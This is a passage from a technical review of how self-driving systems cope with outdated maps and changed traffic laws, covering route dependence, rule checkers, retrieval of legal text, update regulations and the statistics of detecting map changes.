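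*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested longer drives in three simulators built from real recordings. The model's steering determined what it saw next, so small mistakes could build up. Removing the route from a model called garage reduced the share of turns it completed from 40.6% to 21.5% in one simulator and from 51.3% to 22.7% in another.

Gao and colleagues also found that training can make a model more dependent on its route. They pushed a simulated car off its path at junctions and trained their model to steer back. The model learned to do this, partly by following the route more closely. When they displaced the route by 1.75 metres, about half a lane's width, the planned path moved by 67 centimetres (38% of the displacement). The path of a comparison model, trained for just as long but without the pushes, moved by 30 centimetres (17%).

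This dependence affected the driving. One simulator supplied a rough route that was metres from the correct lane at corners. Before the extra training, the model drove 12 of the turns without trouble. Afterwards, it managed only two of them with the rough route, but 11 with an accurate one.

Gao and colleagues then shifted the route by up to three metres in two-thirds of the training drives while still teaching the car to return to the correct lane. When the route was displaced, the planned path now moved by only 18% of that distance, and the model completed six of the 12 turns with the rough route. Across all the turns in the three simulators, though, its results were not statistically significantly better than the comparison model's.

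As with map drawing, a model trained with accurate guidance comes to depend on it, and inaccurate guidance in training reduces that dependence. But the routes in these tests were imprecise or missing, and none of the experiments measured driving with a map or route that had been right until the road changed. Unlike a displaced route, which still leads to the correct street, an outdated one may lead down a street that has since closed.

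### Driving without a stored map

One proposed solution to outdated maps is to stop storing maps and have the car draw the road from its sensor data. Zhang, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) give an example in favour of this approach in *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving*. They fitted a golf cart with cameras and a laser scanner and drove it around a university campus. At a junction under construction, their network drew the narrowed road behind temporary white barriers, while an old satellite image still showed the previous layout. The network did less well on the other side of the junction, where orange posts blocked the view.

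The same project shows how badly a sensor-only system can do in an unfamiliar place. Before training on campus data, the network scored 48.8% on its original dataset and 13.0% on the campus. Training with campus data raised the campus score to 56.9%. The researchers randomly split scenes from the same four campus areas between training and testing, so the 56.9% doesn't show how the network would do on a new street.

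Distance is a further problem. Monninger and colleagues tested their design on areas of different sizes, each with the car in the middle:

| Area drawn | Farthest point straight ahead | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 30 m | 30 m | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| 80 × 40 m | 40 m | 20.9% | 21.9% |
| 100 × 50 m | 50 m | 22.4% | 26.6% |
| 120 × 60 m | 60 m | 11.8% | 18.0% |
| 150 × 75 m | 75 m | 6.1% | 9.6% |

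The first two rows use stricter limits for a correct line, so their scores can't be compared with those in the other three. The score without a map fell from 22.4% in the 100-metre area to 6.1% in the 150-metre area. *ReSMap* (2026) likewise says that evidence from a car's own sensors becomes sparser and less reliable with distance.

At 100 km/h, a car covers 75 metres in 2.7 seconds, so a system that can't draw the road that far ahead has little time to prepare for a bend or a lane that ends. This matters less in slow traffic, because the car can redraw the distant road as it gets closer. The navigation map didn't improve the overall score in the smallest area, so a car that needed only the nearest 30 metres could do without it. In the largest area, the score was below 10% even with the map.

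A driving network without a stored map may also hold memorised streets in its weights. MapTRv2, the camera-only network on which MapEX builds, scored 61.5% when some test streets had also appeared in training. Shon and colleagues list it at 29.9% on a version of the same dataset in which training and test share no streets. Some of the gap may come from harder scenes, since the test streets differ, but Shon and colleagues warn that networks can memorise the layout of places in their training data. A memorised layout would be out of date once a city rebuilt the street.

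Researchers still use several kinds of stored information. *AutoE2E* (2026) presents a driving model that requires an HD map and leaves a version with a simpler navigation map for later. *ReSMap* uses satellite images to help draw the road and as a backup when sensors fail. Those images also go out of date, as the one of the campus junction did.

Combining a navigation map with cameras keeps some of the map's benefit at a distance, but it doesn't remove the risk from an outdated entry. The map helps most for areas far ahead or hidden by obstacles, where the cameras provide the least evidence to correct it.

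## What happens when a traffic rule changes

Researchers can give a network a different map without retraining it, as they did in the experiments with altered maps. A learned traffic rule is harder to replace because it is spread through the network's weights and comes from recordings of people driving under the law at the time.

### How a model learns a rule from examples

A network trained by imitation learns traffic rules only from recordings of what drivers did. If 80% of drivers turned right on red in scenes that look alike, the network will assign the turn a probability of about 80% without being given the law that permits it.

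Suppose a developer has 10,000 such recordings, 8,000 of which show a turn, and the city then bans turning on red. The images are still accurate, but the recorded response in those 8,000 is now illegal. Even if every driver in the new recordings waits, the developer must add more than 6,000 of them to the old ones before waiting becomes the more likely action, and 150,000 to reduce the probability of a turn to 5%. If 10% of drivers in the new recordings ignore the ban, the probability will never fall below 10%.

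Deleting the old recordings works faster, but the developer has to know which ones to delete. The ban applies in one city from a certain date, and identical-looking recordings from a city without a ban are still good examples. Every recording therefore needs to be labeled with its place and date. A network that drives in both cities also needs an input that identifies which rule applies, since images of the road may not show it.

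Developers who use reinforcement learning can write the law into the reward, for instance as a penalty for crossing the stop line on red. But Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* that the trained network still holds the rule only implicitly. A new penalty has no effect until the developer retrains the network.

### Three ways to bring a car up to date

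During the 2022 Winter Olympics, Beijing reserved some lanes for vehicles connected with the Games. A developer would need recordings or simulations of driving with the reserved lanes to retrain a network for this rule, and the Games might be over before the new version was ready. Liu and colleagues argue that retraining for every change in the law would cost too much, could keep cars off the road until it was finished, and may be pointless for a temporary rule.

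Another approach is to make the law one of the network's inputs, so that the network learns to drive under several versions of the law. This requires a lot of training data for each version, and the network can't handle a new kind of law that nobody thought of during training.

A separate rule checker, like the filter suggested for Broad Street, rejects any path that breaks a written rule. When a traffic rule changes, an engineer can edit the written rule without retraining the network. But if the checker rejects the network's path, another planner has to supply a legal one, and the car loses the network's skill while that planner is in use.

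The third remedy, retrieval, keeps the law as text. Software describes the scene, searches a legal database for the provisions that apply, and passes them to a language model, which turns them into instructions for the car. When the law changes, somebody still has to replace the old text, but they don't have to translate the new text into code. The car still needs a planner or checker to carry out the instructions.

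### The Olympic lane in simulation

Liu and colleagues built a rule checker for a network trained by reinforcement learning. They rewrite each law in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Most laws take this form:

always (if p, then q)

Here p is the situation that triggers the law and q is what the law requires. For a red light, p is "the light for this lane is red" and q is "the car doesn't pass the stop line". Numbers for phrases such as "safe distance" have to come from experts or traffic statistics.

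The car then makes each decision as follows:

1. The network chooses a target, which consists of a lane (left, current or right) and an acceleration.
2. Software draws a smooth path to the target and predicts how other traffic will move.
3. The checker tests the whole path against the law, and the car follows it if it is legal.
4. If it isn't, a backup planner draws paths to several other targets, discards the unsafe and illegal ones, and picks the best of the rest.
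5. If no legal path is left, the car continues along the last legal path it stored.

The checker has to look ahead because a warning at the stop line would come too late for the car to brake.

The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one case, the car came up behind a slow vehicle on a three-lane road whose left lane was reserved for Olympic traffic. The network had never trained with that rule, so it moved left to keep its speed. With the checker switched on, the backup planner generated eight paths, rejected the illegal and unsafe ones, and steered the car into the right lane.

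The other case used a law that sets how far ahead an overtaking car must be before it returns to its lane. Liu and colleagues tried three versions of the minimum gap: a fixed 12 metres, 18 metres minus 1.5 times the difference in speed in metres per second, and the larger of the two. A car travelling 2 metres per second faster than the vehicle it is passing would need gaps of 12, 15 and 15 metres respectively. At 6 metres per second faster, it would need 12, 9 and 12 metres. The network tried to return when it was safe but still too early under the law, and the backup planner kept the car going straight instead under all three versions.

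In both cases, the car obeyed a rule the network had never learned, without retraining. But Liu and colleagues report no success rate or number of runs. Each simulation had only one other vehicle and one changing law, and the method assumes that the car correctly predicts how other traffic will move.

The simulation also gave the checker the new law and the position of the reserved lane. On a real road, the checker would have to get both from a map, a sign or an official notice. It might also work poorly when a rule takes effect. If a lane becomes reserved while the car is in it, every new path starts in a lane the car may not use, and the stored path was legal only under the old rule.

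### Deriving requirements from the text of the law

In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) write that expressing laws in logic, and updating that logic as the laws change, takes a lot of work. Their pipeline, released in April 2026, uses the language model Qwen3-8B to extract driving requirements from Chinese traffic law. They split four national laws and a national standard into 310 provisions and tagged each one from a list of 227 road features and conditions, such as "T-intersection".

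A scene gets tags from the same list. The software retrieves a provision only if the scene has all of that provision's tags. The language model then sorts the retrieved provisions into things the car must do and things it must not do.

To match provisions to tags automatically, Jian and colleagues trained a short list of numbers for each tag, which they add to the model's input. The model's own weights don't change. They compared the tags it chose with tags chosen by people:

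| Method | Share of the right tags found | Share of chosen tags that were right | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 95.6% | 19.3% | 30.4% |
| Model fine-tuned on tagged provisions | 39.0% | 87.3% | 44.1% |
| Model with passages from a guide to traffic scenarios | 92.5% | 39.7% | 51.3% |
| Jian and colleagues' method | 95.3% | 76.3% | 80.4% |

On its own, the language model added tags for things that often occur together. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model tended to tag it "intersection" even when the law didn't limit it to intersections. In this design, the extra tag would prevent the software from ever retrieving the provision for a traffic light in the middle of a block. A missing tag makes the provision apply in too many places.

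For the main test, the researchers used OnSite, a public collection of 5,897 Chinese traffic scenarios. They cut these into 104,608 segments and merged segments with identical tags, which left 896 combinations. For each combination, they worked out the legal requirements by hand and compared the wording with the pipeline's. The pipeline scored 73.3% for things the car must do and 77.2% for things it must not do. The best scores from other methods were 36.4% and 39.0%. The paper reports the gains as 36.9% and 38.2%, but these are differences in percentage points, and the scores roughly doubled.

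These scores measure how many words the two versions have in common, not the percentage of requirements that were correct. If the right answer is "keep speed below 20 mph" and the software produces "keep speed below 30 mph", four of the five words match and the score is 80%. A requirement with an outdated speed limit could therefore score higher than the pipeline's average.

Relying on a model's memory of the law worked poorly compared with looking the law up. Qwen3-8B answered textbook questions from the driving licence exam well, but without the legal text it scored only 23.4% on what the car must do in a scene. Further training on the text of the law raised this score to 26.5%, but would also store the law in the model's weights instead of in a text it can look up.

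The pipeline's learned tags are also hard to inspect. Jian and colleagues replaced the trained numbers with written definitions, which an engineer can read and correct. The matching score fell only from 80.4% to 76.4%, but the input became about 17 times as long. A developer who expects the law to change often might accept the lower score and longer input.

In a field test, the researchers used the pipeline to monitor 20 self-driving systems at a national competition, on real roads with simulated traffic. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, and 85% illegally crossed or straddled lane markings. Nothing suggests that those laws had recently changed. Because many systems break long-standing rules, a violation soon after a law changes is weak evidence that the car was using the old rule.

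Jian and colleagues cite changes in the law as one reason for their work, but none of their tests involves an amended law. In principle, an update would mean replacing one provision and tagging the new text. A law about something the 227 tags don't cover, such as a new type of lane, would need a new tag and more training.

They also attached the derived requirements to more than 1,500 km of OpenStreetMap roads in nine areas of the United States and China where robotaxis operate. A car can read these requirements faster than it can query a language model, but they are another stored copy, so when the law changes, the operator has to find and replace every requirement that came from the old text.

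### Driving under another country's rules

Some researchers study a driver who moves to a place with different laws, which is easier to test than a change in the law itself. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024) presents LLaDA, a system that uses a language model to revise driving plans. It takes a description of the scene, an unexpected situation and the original plan, and produces a new plan that should follow local law. In a self-driving car, another planner then turns the new plan into a path. LLaDA can also advise tourists, but only when they ask, and a tourist who doesn't know that turning on red is illegal has no reason to ask.

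Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argue in *No driver, No Regulation?* that traffic laws in different countries restrict much the same behaviour and differ mainly in their thresholds, such as the maximum speed. If so, one set of written rules could serve many countries with different numbers filled in, and some changes over time, such as Wales's move from 30 to 20 mph, would need only a new number. A turning ban or a new one-way street changes which manoeuvres are legal, so a new number isn't enough.

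The right response to the same scene can differ between countries, just as it can before and after a rule change. Testing a system in another country can therefore show whether it follows an unfamiliar rule once it has the text, but gives much less evidence about whether it would discover a change at home. A car can use its position to tell that it has crossed a border and load the new country's rules. When a law changes at midnight, the car cannot detect this from its position, so it needs the date and a notice of the change.

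A long-established foreign rule also comes with years of recordings, accurate handbooks and local drivers who know it. When a new rule takes effect, there are no recordings of people following it, many drivers still follow the old one, and the handbook may be out of date.

### When the rulebook is wrong

The rule checker and the retrieval system both rely on a rulebook, which can also be outdated. Jian and colleagues list driver handbooks from a website as their source for US states. A handbook summarises state law and may not include a city's own rules, so a car that relied on one could miss a turning ban that applies only in parts of Atlanta.

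A self-driving car can also keep applying an exception after the law behind it has changed. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) designed *μDrive*, a language in which riders can write driving preferences for a self-driving car. One example is for Madeira, where they say drivers on the VR1 motorway may go 10 km/h above the normal limit in good weather. The rule starts when the car enters a motorway, raises its maximum speed by 10 km/h if there is no rain, fog or snow, and ends when the car leaves. If Madeira withdrew the allowance, the rule would still raise the car's maximum speed until somebody deleted it.

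The rule in this example could also easily be applied in the wrong place. Its title includes Madeira, but its conditions cover only the motorway and the weather, so a car that used the rule in another country would speed there as well.

Ambiguity is harder to fix, because the written law may have no single correct translation into code. Yu and colleagues examined 25 articles on driving in China's traffic regulations and found no further definition of the duty to "not hinder" other road users. In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) argue that laws for drivers deliberately use vague phrases such as "reasonable care and attention" to cover situations nobody foresaw. An engineer who replaces such a phrase with a fixed distance gets a rule that software can check, but that may be too strict on one road and too lenient on another.

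Some rules also assume a human driver. McLachlan and colleagues cite Britain's Highway Code, which tells drivers to use their mirrors throughout a journey. A car with sensors on every side may not need mirrors, so the engineer has to decide whether the car must follow the rule's wording or only its purpose.

Even a clear law can be misread once it is written as a logical formula. Liu and colleagues use the symbol ∨ for "and", while most logicians use it for "or". Their formula for the Olympic lane forbids a car from being in the special lane *and* lacking permission. An engineer who read the symbol in the usual way would forbid a car from being in the lane *or* lacking permission, so an ordinary car would break the law in every lane.

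A rulebook is still useful despite these problems, because an engineer can read and correct it. But a rule checker with an outdated rule could override a network that has learned the new one, so the operator needs a reliable way to find out when the law changes.

### Official sources of current rules

In England, councils usually introduce one-way streets, turning bans and local speed limits through traffic regulation orders, which are legal documents that set out the restriction, where it applies and when it starts. A digital order gives the same details in a form that software can read. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government require traffic authorities to supply this information digitally.

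With a digital order, an operator could load a new one-way street in advance and have every car switch to the new rule at the right time. But a car could still break a valid rule that nobody had entered, unless the law also suspended any rule missing from the data, as Templeton proposed for signs.

Orders also don't cover every rule. National law sets default speed limits and the meaning of signs, so the operator has to track changes to that law too. And the street may not match the order. If roadworks finish two days early and workers remove the signs, the data could still show a temporary one-way system until the authority corrects it.

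### Legal duties to update

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. To get a permit to deploy these vehicles, a manufacturer must certify that it will update the driving system "by the effective date of any changes" in the state's Vehicle Code and in local ordinances that apply to driving.

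In California, a ban like Atlanta's would therefore require an update from the day it took effect, even if the signs went up months later, as they did in Atlanta by some accounts. The update would have to include a start date, as with the Welsh speed limits.

The duty to update maps is looser. The California DMV's regulations require manufacturers to certify that they have processes for updating maps "on a continual basis" as roads change, taking account of reliable public information where appropriate. The regulations don't set a number of days, so if a city narrows a junction without changing the law, the manufacturer has no fixed deadline for correcting its map.

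Manufacturers must also tell users when an update is available. If somebody else owns or leases the car, the manufacturer must not let it drive itself on public roads until it has the available updates. This applies only to updates the manufacturer has fully tested and released. If the manufacturer hasn't noticed a change in the law, there is no update to install, and this safeguard won't stop the car from driving itself.

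International rules focus more on approving a vehicle before it goes on sale. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires the driving system to comply with traffic rules. A UN forum adopted a broader regulation on automated driving in June 2026. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to show compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. A car could pass all of these and still break a law that changed a month later, unless the manufacturer also had to keep its traffic rules up to date.

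A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to draft Regulation 185 on automated driving systems. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. Otherwise, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected it to take effect sooner, about a month after its adoption.

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The notice makes the manufacturer responsible for the violation. It can also alert the manufacturer to a rule it has missed, but only after an officer has seen a car break that rule.

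## Detecting an outdated map by comparing it with the road

A new traffic rule can take effect without changing how the street looks, but a passing car's sensors can detect a repainted lane or a removed crosswalk. Map change detection means comparing what the sensors detect with the stored map to decide whether the map still matches the road.

The camera and the map can also disagree when the road has not changed. A lorry can hide a lane line, snow can cover a crosswalk, or an error in the car's estimated position can make every line appear half a metre out of place. A detector has to ignore these differences and still detect when one crosswalk has been removed from an otherwise unchanged junction.

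### Comparing a map with a camera image

The most obvious design detects objects and then matches them with map entries. For traffic lights, one program finds the lights in the camera image. Another works out where the lights on the map should appear in that image and tries to match them with the detected lights. A detected light with no match may be new, and a map entry with no match may be out of date.

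An error in the first step affects the last one. Object detectors report only objects whose confidence score exceeds a set threshold, so a real light in strong glare may score just below it and go unreported. The matching program then finds no detected light at that spot and marks a correct map entry for deletion.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this in *Diff-Net* by giving the map and the image to one network. Their system, developed at the Chinese company Baidu, draws the mapped traffic lights as solid shapes on a blank picture from the camera's viewpoint. The network converts the drawing and the photograph into grids of numbers, calculates the difference between them, and is trained to mark each light as correct, missing from the map or due for deletion. A later version also uses information from earlier video frames.

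They tested both designs on 44 video clips of real traffic-light changes in four Chinese cities, although the training data came only from Beijing. The detect-and-match system chose the right answer for 55.8% of the clips. The single network reached 72.5%, and 81.0% when it was also given the earlier frames.

He and colleagues consider the system ready to help maintain maps. With only 44 clips, though, a score of 81% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 67% to 90%. They chose the clips because a light had changed, so the test doesn't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm on an ordinary street. False alarms matter less in map maintenance than in a moving car, because somebody can look at the image before editing the map.

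### The "Trust, but Verify" benchmark

Lambert and Hays built the first public collection of real changes to lane lines and crosswalks. Their "Trust, but Verify" dataset contains 1,043 drives by Argo AI's cars in six US cities, lasting 54 seconds on average. Each drive includes images from seven cameras, scans from two lidars (laser scanners) and the map the car was carrying at the time.

The training set consisted of the 799 drives in which the map was correct. The other 244 drives, most of which include a real change, were used for validation and testing. Real changes were too rare to use for training as well, so a script altered correct maps to create examples of outdated ones. The script could add or delete a crosswalk, add a bike lane, delete a lane marking, or change a marking's colour or pattern. Hand-written rules kept the edits plausible.

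Their main network receives the front camera's image, a picture of the map drawn from the same viewpoint, and labels from another network that mark features such as crosswalks and bike lanes. A crosswalk behind a bus and a crosswalk that the city has removed are both absent from the camera image. To tell the two cases apart, software uses the lidar scans to leave hidden features out of the map picture.

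The best results came from early fusion, in which the network receives all these pictures as layers of one image. In late fusion, separate branches process the camera image and the map, and the network compares only their outputs. On real changes, late fusion scored 49.6%, which is no better than guessing, and early fusion scored 72.3%. Some of that advantage came from the labels, which the late-fusion version didn't have. Without them, early fusion scored 68.2%. Lambert and Hays think early fusion works better because each map line stays aligned with the matching part of the camera image.

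Each score is a mean accuracy, the average of the share of changed scenes that the network flags and the share of unchanged scenes that it clears. A detector that never flagged a scene would score 50%. The front-camera network scored 84% on scripted changes and 72% on real ones, where it flagged 67% of changed scenes and cleared 78% of unchanged ones.

The test covered changes within 20 metres of the car. At 50 km/h, a car travels that far in 1.4 seconds, so even a correct alarm may come too late for a smooth lane change.

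### Why the score fell on real changes

The network's 84% score on scripted changes probably overstated its ability to compare a map with a road. Lambert and Hays also trained a version that received only the map, with no camera image or labels, and it also scored 84%. It must have learned to recognise maps that the script had edited. They found that it was influenced by oddities in the map, such as lopsided crosswalk layouts and lanes divided differently on the two sides of a road.

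The map-only version scored 54% on real changes. It may have done slightly better than chance because cities sometimes fix odd layouts. For example, if a city adds three crosswalks to a junction that had only one, the old map shows an odd layout and is also out of date.

Scripted changes can also lead a developer to choose the wrong design. A network that used an overhead view, assembled from all seven cameras, scored 91% on scripted changes and 67% on real ones. The front-camera network did worse on scripted changes but better on real ones, partly because it had the easier task of judging only what was in front of the car. When both networks had to judge everything within 20 metres of the car, each scored 67%.

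Real changes can be subtle and take many more forms than the six in the script. In one example from the dataset, a faint dark strip on the road is the only trace of the old paint. Lambert and Hays raised the front-camera score to 73.4% by randomly withholding the map or the labels during training, but they judged that such a model was still far from accurate enough to use in a car.

### How often an alarm would be right

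A detector that clears 78% of unchanged scenes sounds useful until one considers how many unchanged scenes there are. Argo's cars entered a changed tile, a 30-metre square of the map, about once in 18,000 visits. Suppose the front-camera detector gives one verdict per visit:

- One visit is to a changed tile, and the detector has a 67% chance of raising an alarm there. That makes 0.67 true alarms on average.
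- The other 17,999 visits are to unchanged tiles, and the detector raises an alarm at 22% of them. That makes about 3,960 false alarms.

Dividing 3,960 by 0.67 gives about 5,910 false alarms for each true one, so about 1 alarm in 6,000 is true. A car would raise about 73 false alarms over the 333 or so tiles of a 10 km route. To make an alarm more likely to be true than false, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 22 in 100 unchanged tiles to about 1 in 27,000, without catching fewer real changes.

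Repeated alarms at one place are better evidence of a change than a single alarm. By Bayes' rule, each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a change by 0.67 ÷ 0.22, or about 3. The odds start at 1 to 17,999, so the probability of a change is 29% after eight alarms and 56% after nine.

The detector misses a third of changes, so even a changed tile has only about a 3% chance of producing nine alarms in nine passes. Each pass without an alarm divides the odds of a change by about 2.4. A more typical record for a changed tile would be 15 alarms in 22 passes, which gives a 71% probability that the tile has changed.

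The more likely a change was to begin with, the fewer alarms it takes to show that the map is probably outdated. In Pittsburgh, about 1 tile in 147 changed over five months. For a car there with a five-month-old map, about 1 alarm in 49 would be true, and five alarms in a row would make a change more likely than not. If the city had announced roadworks that gave the street an even chance of having changed, a single alarm would raise the probability to 75%.

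These figures are rough because the detector's scores apply to individual frames, and a car takes several frames in each tile. Most of the unchanged frames also come from drives that include a change elsewhere, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary streets could be different.

### Pooling reports from many cars

A fleet can pass the same place 22 times in a day, while one car may take weeks. An operator can therefore collect alarms on a central server and wait until enough cars have raised one at the same place. Without pooling, its staff would have far too many alarms to check. With this detector, a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drove 200 km a day would raise nearly six million false alarms and about 1,000 true ones every day.

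Pooling is slow on quiet streets. Collecting 22 passes takes about a day where fleet cars pass 20 times a day, but 11 weeks where they pass twice a week. Templeton expected an unreported change to affect only the first connected car to reach it. But with a detector this weak, many cars would pass before the server had strong evidence that the first alarm was correct, unless a person checked the images sooner.

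Even passes on different days aren't fully independent. A dumpster may sit on the same lane line for a week, and a tree may shade the same crosswalk every afternoon. Cars in one fleet usually run the same network, so brick paving that causes an error in one car will probably cause it in the others.

Suppose one of 18,000 tiles has changed, and 1% of the unchanged tiles trigger a false alarm on every pass because of some permanent feature. About 180 unchanged tiles would then keep raising alarms, along with the changed one. Even after a hundred alarms at one tile, the probability that it had changed would be only about 1 in 180. More passes by the same kind of car can't distinguish these tiles from the changed one, so the operator needs other evidence, such as a different sensor, a notice from the city or a person looking at the images.

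Operators can pool cars' full observations as well as their alarms. In *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), each car maps the lanes, road edges and crosswalks around it and estimates the uncertainty of each point. A server combines these local maps with the existing map, giving more weight to points with less uncertainty. The next cars to pass receive the combined map.

On straight roads in the "Trust, but Verify" collection, this map scored 45.6% in mean average precision on the second pass and 57.6% on the third. Three systems that used a single drive scored between 37.1% and 39.9%. Without the uncertainty estimates, the map's third-pass score was only 50.7%. The test measured how accurate the map became, but not how many passes it took to remove an outdated line.

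If a parked van hides a line and the system mistakes it for a removed one, Du and colleagues rely on correct observations from later cars to outnumber the mistaken one. They propose adding a module to the network to recognise obstructions, so that it can tell a hidden line from a removed one.

Some systems reviewed by Wijaya and colleagues use evidential theory, a way of combining uncertain reports, to decide when to add or remove points. Another refines its confidence in the map over several rounds. To ensure quality, map companies still often update their maps directly instead of relying on crowdsourced reports.

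### Detectors since 2021

RTMap also detects changes. Its network starts with the lines on the stored map and gives each one a confidence score based on the camera images. A low score suggests the line is out of date, and a line the network detects that isn't on the map may be new. As in the earlier work, it was trained on artificial changes, with some lines missing from the map and some false ones added.

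Du and colleagues tested it on real crosswalk changes from "Trust, but Verify" and compared it with the original method. The last column below shows how many independent alarms in a row would make a change more likely than not, assuming 1 in 18,000 visited tiles had changed.

| Detector and test | Changed scenes caught | Unchanged scenes cleared | Alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Hays, front camera | 67% | 78% | 9 |
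| The same, with inputs withheld in training | 72% | 74% | 10 |
| The same, also with larger images | 45% | 88% | 8 |
| Lambert and Hays, crosswalks only | 40.0% | 68.2% | 43 |
| RTMap, crosswalks only | 48.9% | 66.0% | 27 |

The first three rows cover lanes and crosswalks together, so their scores aren't comparable with the last two. RTMap beat the older method on crosswalks, but its mean accuracy was only about 57%. Du and colleagues call this performance robust, which seems too strong for a score so close to chance. The alarm counts for crosswalks are too low, because crosswalk changes alone are rarer than the rate of 1 in 18,000 used here.

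The third row shows why mean accuracy is a poor guide when changes are rare. The version with larger images had the lowest mean accuracy of the first three, at 66%, because it missed more than half of the changes. But it raised so few false alarms that each alarm was stronger evidence of a real change. An operator with many cars might prefer it, since later cars can detect changes that the first one missed.

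Cars locate themselves partly by the map, and RTMap also positioned them more accurately when its network separated outdated lines from reliable ones. The average sideways error fell from 16.3 to 12.5 centimetres.

### Training on more realistic changes

In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) addressed the gap between scripted and real changes by manually editing correct maps from "Trust, but Verify" to create plausible older versions. Each large change, such as an extra lane, consists of small labelled edits to individual map elements, so the network learns both whether something has changed and what. For 111 drives with real changes, they also drew the correct current map, which the original collection lacked.

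One network trained on hand-made changes and another on scripted ones, and both were tested on real changes. The first network's mean accuracy was 3.5 points lower on the real changes than on the kind it had trained on, and the second's was 36.0 points lower.

A small drop doesn't mean that the detector is accurate. Wild and colleagues list a mean accuracy of 64.6% for the version that distinguishes the most kinds of change, so by that measure their detector still makes many errors. The two networks also started from different tests, and part of the 36-point drop may have occurred because the scripted changes were too easy, as they were for the map-only network.

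Wild and colleagues also found that overall scores can hide differences in how map-drawing networks update old maps. Networks trained on four kinds of artificial old map had overall scores between 71.5% and 77.7%, but the one trained on hand-made changes could redraw a complicated junction, while the one trained on scripted edits mostly changed lane markings. The overall score hid this difference because most of every map was unchanged. When they scored the parts separately, their most detailed version reached 78.5% on unchanged elements and 14.0% on changed ones.

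Where the road had stayed the same, as it does nearly everywhere, the more flexible networks were less steady than those trained on random or scripted changes. A network that readily redraws a changed junction may also redraw one that the map already shows correctly.

After a change is detected, a person or software still has to correct the map. Lin, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *SceneEdited*, studied this step for the three-dimensional layer of an HD map, which stores the shapes of buildings, signs and other fixed objects. They made more than 23,000 artificial changes to scenes along 73 km of road. They gave the updating software the exact location of each change in the images, so they report no detection scores.

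Even with that help, adding a missing object from photographs worked poorly. Three systems that reconstruct shapes from images had median errors of about 11 metres. Deleting an object that had gone was much easier, with errors of a few centimetres. However, the cameras sometimes couldn't see the top of the space where a tall building had stood. An operator could therefore use photographs to remove old objects from the map and send a vehicle with lidar to measure new ones.

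Other researchers are collecting examples of real changes by surveying the same area twice. *LoDA* (2026) compares vehicle lidar surveys of Subiaco from 2023 and 2025. Its method tries to suppress false changes caused by slight misalignment between the surveys, differences in scan density, and objects that the scanner could barely detect. *WHU-Road3D* (2026), a collection of lane-level maps of Chinese streets and expressways, is due to receive new images and revised maps every four years. Comparing the editions could supply more real changes, but updates four years apart are far too infrequent to keep a car's map current.

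Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets*, distinguish a lack of training data from a lack of data for trustworthy testing. Researchers can make more training examples by editing maps, as Wild and colleagues did, but they need real changes for testing. ArgoTweak's 111 drives with real changes cover a small sample of those road authorities make. Schwarzkopf and colleagues also found that software can efficiently search finished maps for defects and wrong labels, which could remove some errors before a car uses the map.

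### What a car should do after an alarm

A car that raises 73 false alarms on a 10 km route can't treat every alarm as an emergency. If it lost five seconds at each one, the trip would take about six minutes longer, and the repeated braking could cause collisions. The car's response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how serious a mistake would be.

Reporting is the simplest response, because the car can save the images and send them to the server without changing how it drives. The report should include passes without an alarm as well as those with one, because the server needs both to estimate whether the road has changed.

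When the map and sensors disagree about a physical object, the car can usually avoid any space that either one shows as blocked. It can then stop for a barrier without first determining whether the map is out of date. If the map shows a traffic island that the city has removed, the car will steer around an empty patch of road, which is normally harmless. Sensors can also be wrong, as when a Tesla's software mistook the moon for a traffic light, so the car shouldn't always rely on them over the map.

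The same caution works for some rules. If either the map or the camera shows a crosswalk, the car can prepare to give way. This caution works less well for speed limits, because a car that misreads a sign and slows to 30 km/h on a motorway creates a new danger.

Sometimes neither the map nor the sensor data is the more cautious one to follow. When a city shifts the lanes sideways, for example, the car has to follow either the old lines or the new ones. If its sensors show the new lines clearly, it should follow them, slow down and stop relying on the map for the next stretch of road. If the old lines are still visible too, slowing down gives the car time to collect more images and see which lines other drivers follow.

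On a street like Broad Street, where the permitted direction may have changed, the safest choice is to change route before entering. One car's detour causes little disruption, but an operator should wait for stronger evidence before diverting its whole fleet, because that could clog side roads, as Google's false closures did beside the A9.

Remote staff can help when the car can't find a safe path. They couldn't answer millions of false alarms a day, so the car should call them only after simpler responses have failed. By then it should have stopped or slowed in a safe place, if possible.

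None of these detection studies tested how a car should respond. Waymo's measures for its deployed fleet after its June 2026 recall included slowing down and remote help, but only for freeway construction zones. The filing doesn't say whether a conflict between map and sensors triggers either response.

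## Detecting outdated behaviour in a learned driving model

A car can check a crosswalk on its map against the road, but developers can't look up a rule such as "turn right on red" in a learned driving model. They have to rely on indirect signs that the learned behaviour is out of date. Recent camera images may differ from the training data, several models may produce different driving decisions for the same situation, or the car may start making more errors.

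### Comparing recent images with the training data

A developer can use a two-sample test to check whether chance could explain the difference between two groups of measurements. Software first turns each image into features, which are numbers describing its content. Suppose one feature measures the amount of cycle-lane paint, and four training images score 1, 2, 2 and 3 while four recent images score 5, 6, 6 and 7. The averages are 2 and 6.

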